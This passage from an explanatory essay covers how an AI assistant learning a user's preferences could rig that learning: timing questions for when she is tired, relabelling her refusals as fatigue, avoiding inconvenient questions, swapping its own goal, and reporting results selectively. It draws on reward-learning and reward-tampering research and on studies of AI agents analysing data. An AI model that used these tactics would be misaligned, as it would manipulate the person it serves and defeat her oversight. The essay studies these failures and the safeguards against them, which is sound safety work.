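| Lowers the weight of rested judgements from 1 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Files three rested refusals under "fatigue" | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Even if every new late answer favours spending, the late judgements can subtract at most 3.5 from the log odds because of the cap. The rested judgements add 4, so the probability stays above 0.62.

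But a cap limits only how much a condition can count, so the assistant can still give the rested judgements too little weight. If the assistant sets the cap itself, it can make spending win by choosing any figure above 7. It can also get around the cap by splitting "late" into "after midnight" and "after two" and giving each its own cap. With 14 judgements in each, the probability returns to 0.5. A similar cap on rested judgements would also stop the assistant from becoming more certain, however many of them it collected.

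### Defensible choices that lean one way

An assistant can do all of this without trying to deceive. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, asked AI agents to analyse data on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short statement of belief on one side and told it to analyse the data rigorously, but did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

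On immigration, agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions. The gap between their estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Shuffling the data to remove any real connection reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round and drifted apart as each agent decided what to try next. The agents then widened the gap further by tending to report results that suited their beliefs.

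In one case, two agents saw nearly the same negative estimate. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Similarly, an assistant that hears Ana refuse a coat can take the refusal as her preference, or attribute it to tiredness and ask again later.

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports. For 31 of a sample of 40 reports, most of the assigned human experts found no major error. The researchers had planted the beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show how biased an ordinary assistant is. But training can make an assistant biased, for instance if it earns more reward from purchases than from savings.

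### Why an AI might avoid asking

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, described how an AI that is still learning its values can gain by steering what it learns. In a footnote, he suggested that the AI could ask people certain questions when they are particularly tired or alert.

His main example borrows from a comedy sketch. An AI thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can ask which is right, and it already expects the answer to be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. It chooses not to ask, because it will then remain undecided and can cause three deaths for an expected score of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

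The mistake is that the AI can predict which way its values will move but doesn't move them until it has asked. Armstrong proposed a rule that he called *conservation of expected ethics*:

expected probability that a value is correct after any action = its probability now

He found that this rule isn't strict enough. Suppose the AI will learn whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and expects that if it asks which is right, it will be told the harder one. Each still has a probability of one half of being right, so the AI obeys the rule, but it scores more by not asking. The rule must therefore also hold given any fact the AI might learn.

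Ana's assistant breaks the rule when it collects more late judgements. If the formula with a β of 0.25 were right for her, she would choose saving in about 55% of new late judgements, and her answers would not change the probability on average. Judging by her record, she would choose saving in 21% of them. An assistant that expects 21% but updates as if the formula were right can predict which way more questions will move its conclusion.

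### Rigging and influence

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a general theory. They consider an AI that learns its reward function while acting on it. A *learning process* is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, based on everything the AI has done and observed. Weighting the reward functions by these probabilities gives an average reward function. The process is *riggable* if the AI's actions can change the average it should expect to end up with, and *unriggable* otherwise.

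In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. An assistant that asked Ana once and accepted her answer could similarly influence that answer by choosing when to ask. Based on her record, it would hear "saving" 83% of the time if it asked when she was rested and 21% of the time if it asked late at night.

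A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts the AI can discover but not change. The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree. If each parent is independently as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because the choice of parent determines the answer whenever they disagree. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested that an uninfluenceable process prevents the AI from affecting the result in any individual case, while an unriggable one only prevents it from affecting the result on average.

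An AI's influence on its own goal can do harm even if the effect averages out. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and the AI is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

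### Accepting a loss under every goal

A riggable process can also lead an AI to do something that is worse whatever the right goal is. Armstrong and colleagues suppose that becoming a banker earns 10 points if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 point if medicine is the goal. Asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

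| | Score if banking is the goal | Score if medicine is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But the child will use the banking column after asking the mother and the medicine column after asking the father, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. Similarly, an assistant that could get a high score more easily when Ana wanted to spend could have a reason to keep her up until midnight before asking her, although losing sleep is bad for her whatever she prefers.

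Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI following its best strategy never accepts such a loss if the process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, the loss may not occur with the reward functions as they stand, but there is always a way to reassign them among the possible answers so that it does.

They also trained simple agents on the parents example in a small grid. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them, stayed undecided and went for the banker's money. It expected 4.9 points but scored −0.1 by the doctor's standard. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still walked over to hear her say it, because only her spoken answer would change its goal. The detour reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5.

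Checking whether a source is reliable can make the learning process easier to manipulate. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, an AI meets two guards, one truthful and one a liar. If it asks one at random and accepts the answer, the process is unriggable, though it may learn the wrong thing. If it changes its goal only after it has identified the truthful guard with certainty and asked him, it can keep its current goal by stopping the investigation whenever it expects an inconvenient answer. Similarly, an assistant that must confirm that Ana is rested before it counts her refusal can avoid counting it by not checking.

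### Asking what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can become uninfluenceable if the AI pursues the goal it would have learned by following some fixed default behaviour. For example, designers might tell the AI to pursue whatever goal people would have written down in an hour if they had never switched it on. The AI can still write down a goal itself, but that is no evidence of what people would have written.

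In the grid experiments, the default was to ask the mother. When the parents were equally likely to give either answer, an ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points but, by the mother's standard, got 2.45 on average, while the agent with the fixed default got 5.0. The mother's answer was correct only because the researchers had chosen her as the default. Similarly, if Ana's assistant has to act on what she would have said at breakfast, whoever chose that moment has decided which of her states counts. The assistant must also estimate an answer she may never have given.

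A reader of the post objected that an uninfluenceable learning process can still reward manipulation. If an AI is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile, nothing it does can change that goal, but it has a good reason to drug the teacher. Such a process prevents the AI from influencing what it learns about its goal, but doesn't guarantee that the goal is good.

### Fixing the rule in advance

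The simplest safeguard is to fix the weighting rule before the assistant starts work. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this can work because an AI can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a causal path from its decisions to its reward. If Ana sets the late β at 0.25 and defines "late" as after midnight, the assistant's decisions no longer affect the weight. They still affect when it asks, and Ana's answers still affect its reward.

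An AI can also affect the wording of the questions people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers changed only the question they asked, which changed how well a system trained on the answers performed. The post *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that gets a reward when a user enters the correct password. The process is unriggable if the bot can send only one fixed message asking for the password, but if it can send any message, it can tell the user what to type.

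A fixed rule also misses decisions that nobody thought to list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which AI agents analysed the same data. About a third of the 1,120 decisions and other items recovered from the agents' work fell outside the researchers' list of analytical choices, and one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. The gap between Miao's agents also remained when the researchers specified in advance the exact quantity to estimate.

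If the rule is wrong, making it unchangeable preserves the error. Ana might have chosen 0.6 without realising that it makes her late purchases outweigh everything she says when rested.

### Giving the decision to someone else

A separate assessor could set the weights and labels without knowing which conclusion the assistant would find easier to act on. Another option is Armstrong's proposal to remove an AI's own stake by compensating it whenever its goal changes. If the AI expects 10 points under its present goal and 1 under the new one, it receives 9 extra points for the change, so it has no reason to resist or encourage the change. But it also has no reason to protect the process that updates its goals, and it will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

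An assessor can be biased even when it has no stake in the outcome. Miao's agents gained nothing from either conclusion, yet a stated belief was enough to sway them. An assessor that believes people should save may attribute Ana's purchases to fatigue more often than her refusals. If it sees only the assistant's final report, it may also find every step reasonable, as the reviewers usually did.

An AI assessor may give way if the assistant argues with it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen language models choose the better of two replies. When Wu calmly told them they had chosen the other reply, nine of the models almost never accepted this. But when Wu put explicit social pressure on them to change their choice, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. The assessor should therefore see Ana's record without the assistant's commentary, although the assistant may still have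 decided what went into it.

### Giving the person control

If only Ana can set a flag, the assistant can't label her refusals as "fatigue". But it can ask "You sound tired, should I ignore that?" after every refusal and never after a purchase. If she says yes three times, the effect is the same as if the assistant had falsely labelled three refusals itself. Letting her flag only general conditions, and only in advance, would prevent this, but it would also leave her unprotected against influences she hasn't noticed.

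Ana could check a log of her judgements, each with its label and weight, and contest any mistakes, but people may not notice them. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI replies and, four times each, showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They detected only 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Many explained why the reply they had rejected was better. Ana would probably remember refusing a coat more clearly than these people remembered unfamiliar text, but she is less likely to remember how tired she was.

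A log of her judgements also doesn't show the questions the assistant decided not to ask. The assistant would need to record those decisions too, including the times when it considered asking her at breakfast but waited until midnight.

### Acting only when the weights agree

The assistant could instead calculate the result under many reasonable weights and act only if the results agree. Miao and colleagues propose something similar for research. They use AI agents to generate thousands of defensible analyses and calculate an *m-value*, the probability that an analysis drawn from this collection would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. For the immigration question, this cost about $100. Of the results human researchers reported, 13.5% were among the most extreme 5% of the collection, which suggests that the researchers had reported selectively.

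For Ana, the assistant could try late weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Five favour saving, five favour spending and one gives even odds, so it should ask her again instead of acting. But if it decides that "less" must mean 0.4 or lower, all the remaining weights favour saving and the disagreement disappears. Anyone who wants to block a conclusion can add weights until the results disagree. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their m-value also depends on which agents and prompts generate the analyses.

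Waiting isn't neutral either. Until the weights agree, Ana's money stays in the account from which she buys coats.

### The dilemma of override

If Ana can cancel her flag at any time, one tap at midnight restores full weight to her late judgements, and the probability that she prefers saving drops from 0.88 to 0.02. An assistant that benefits from her spending only has to persuade her to tap. If she can't cancel the flag, she loses her say in how the assistant interprets her. For example, if she took a job with night shifts, midnight might become her most alert hour, but the assistant would still discount what she said then.

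Armstrong and colleagues describe a general version of this problem. A learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an unriggable one must settle a great deal in advance. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify.

One compromise is to make cancelling a flag slow, as GAMSTOP does. Ana can still buy the coat at midnight, but the flag stays until she confirms, when rested, that she wants to cancel it. The assistant could also be barred from raising the subject first. Like a cooling-off period, the delay protects her from a sales pitch whose effect wears off by morning, but not from a lasting false belief.

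How hard it should be to cancel a flag therefore depends on what the assistant can do with its conclusions. If the assistant only suggests savings plans, a flag cancelled by mistake does little harm, so Ana should be able to cancel flags easily. If the assistant can move her money or lock it away, a wrongly cancelled flag or an outdated one could cost her a great deal, so the assistant should need her fresh consent for each large transfer, regardless of the weights.
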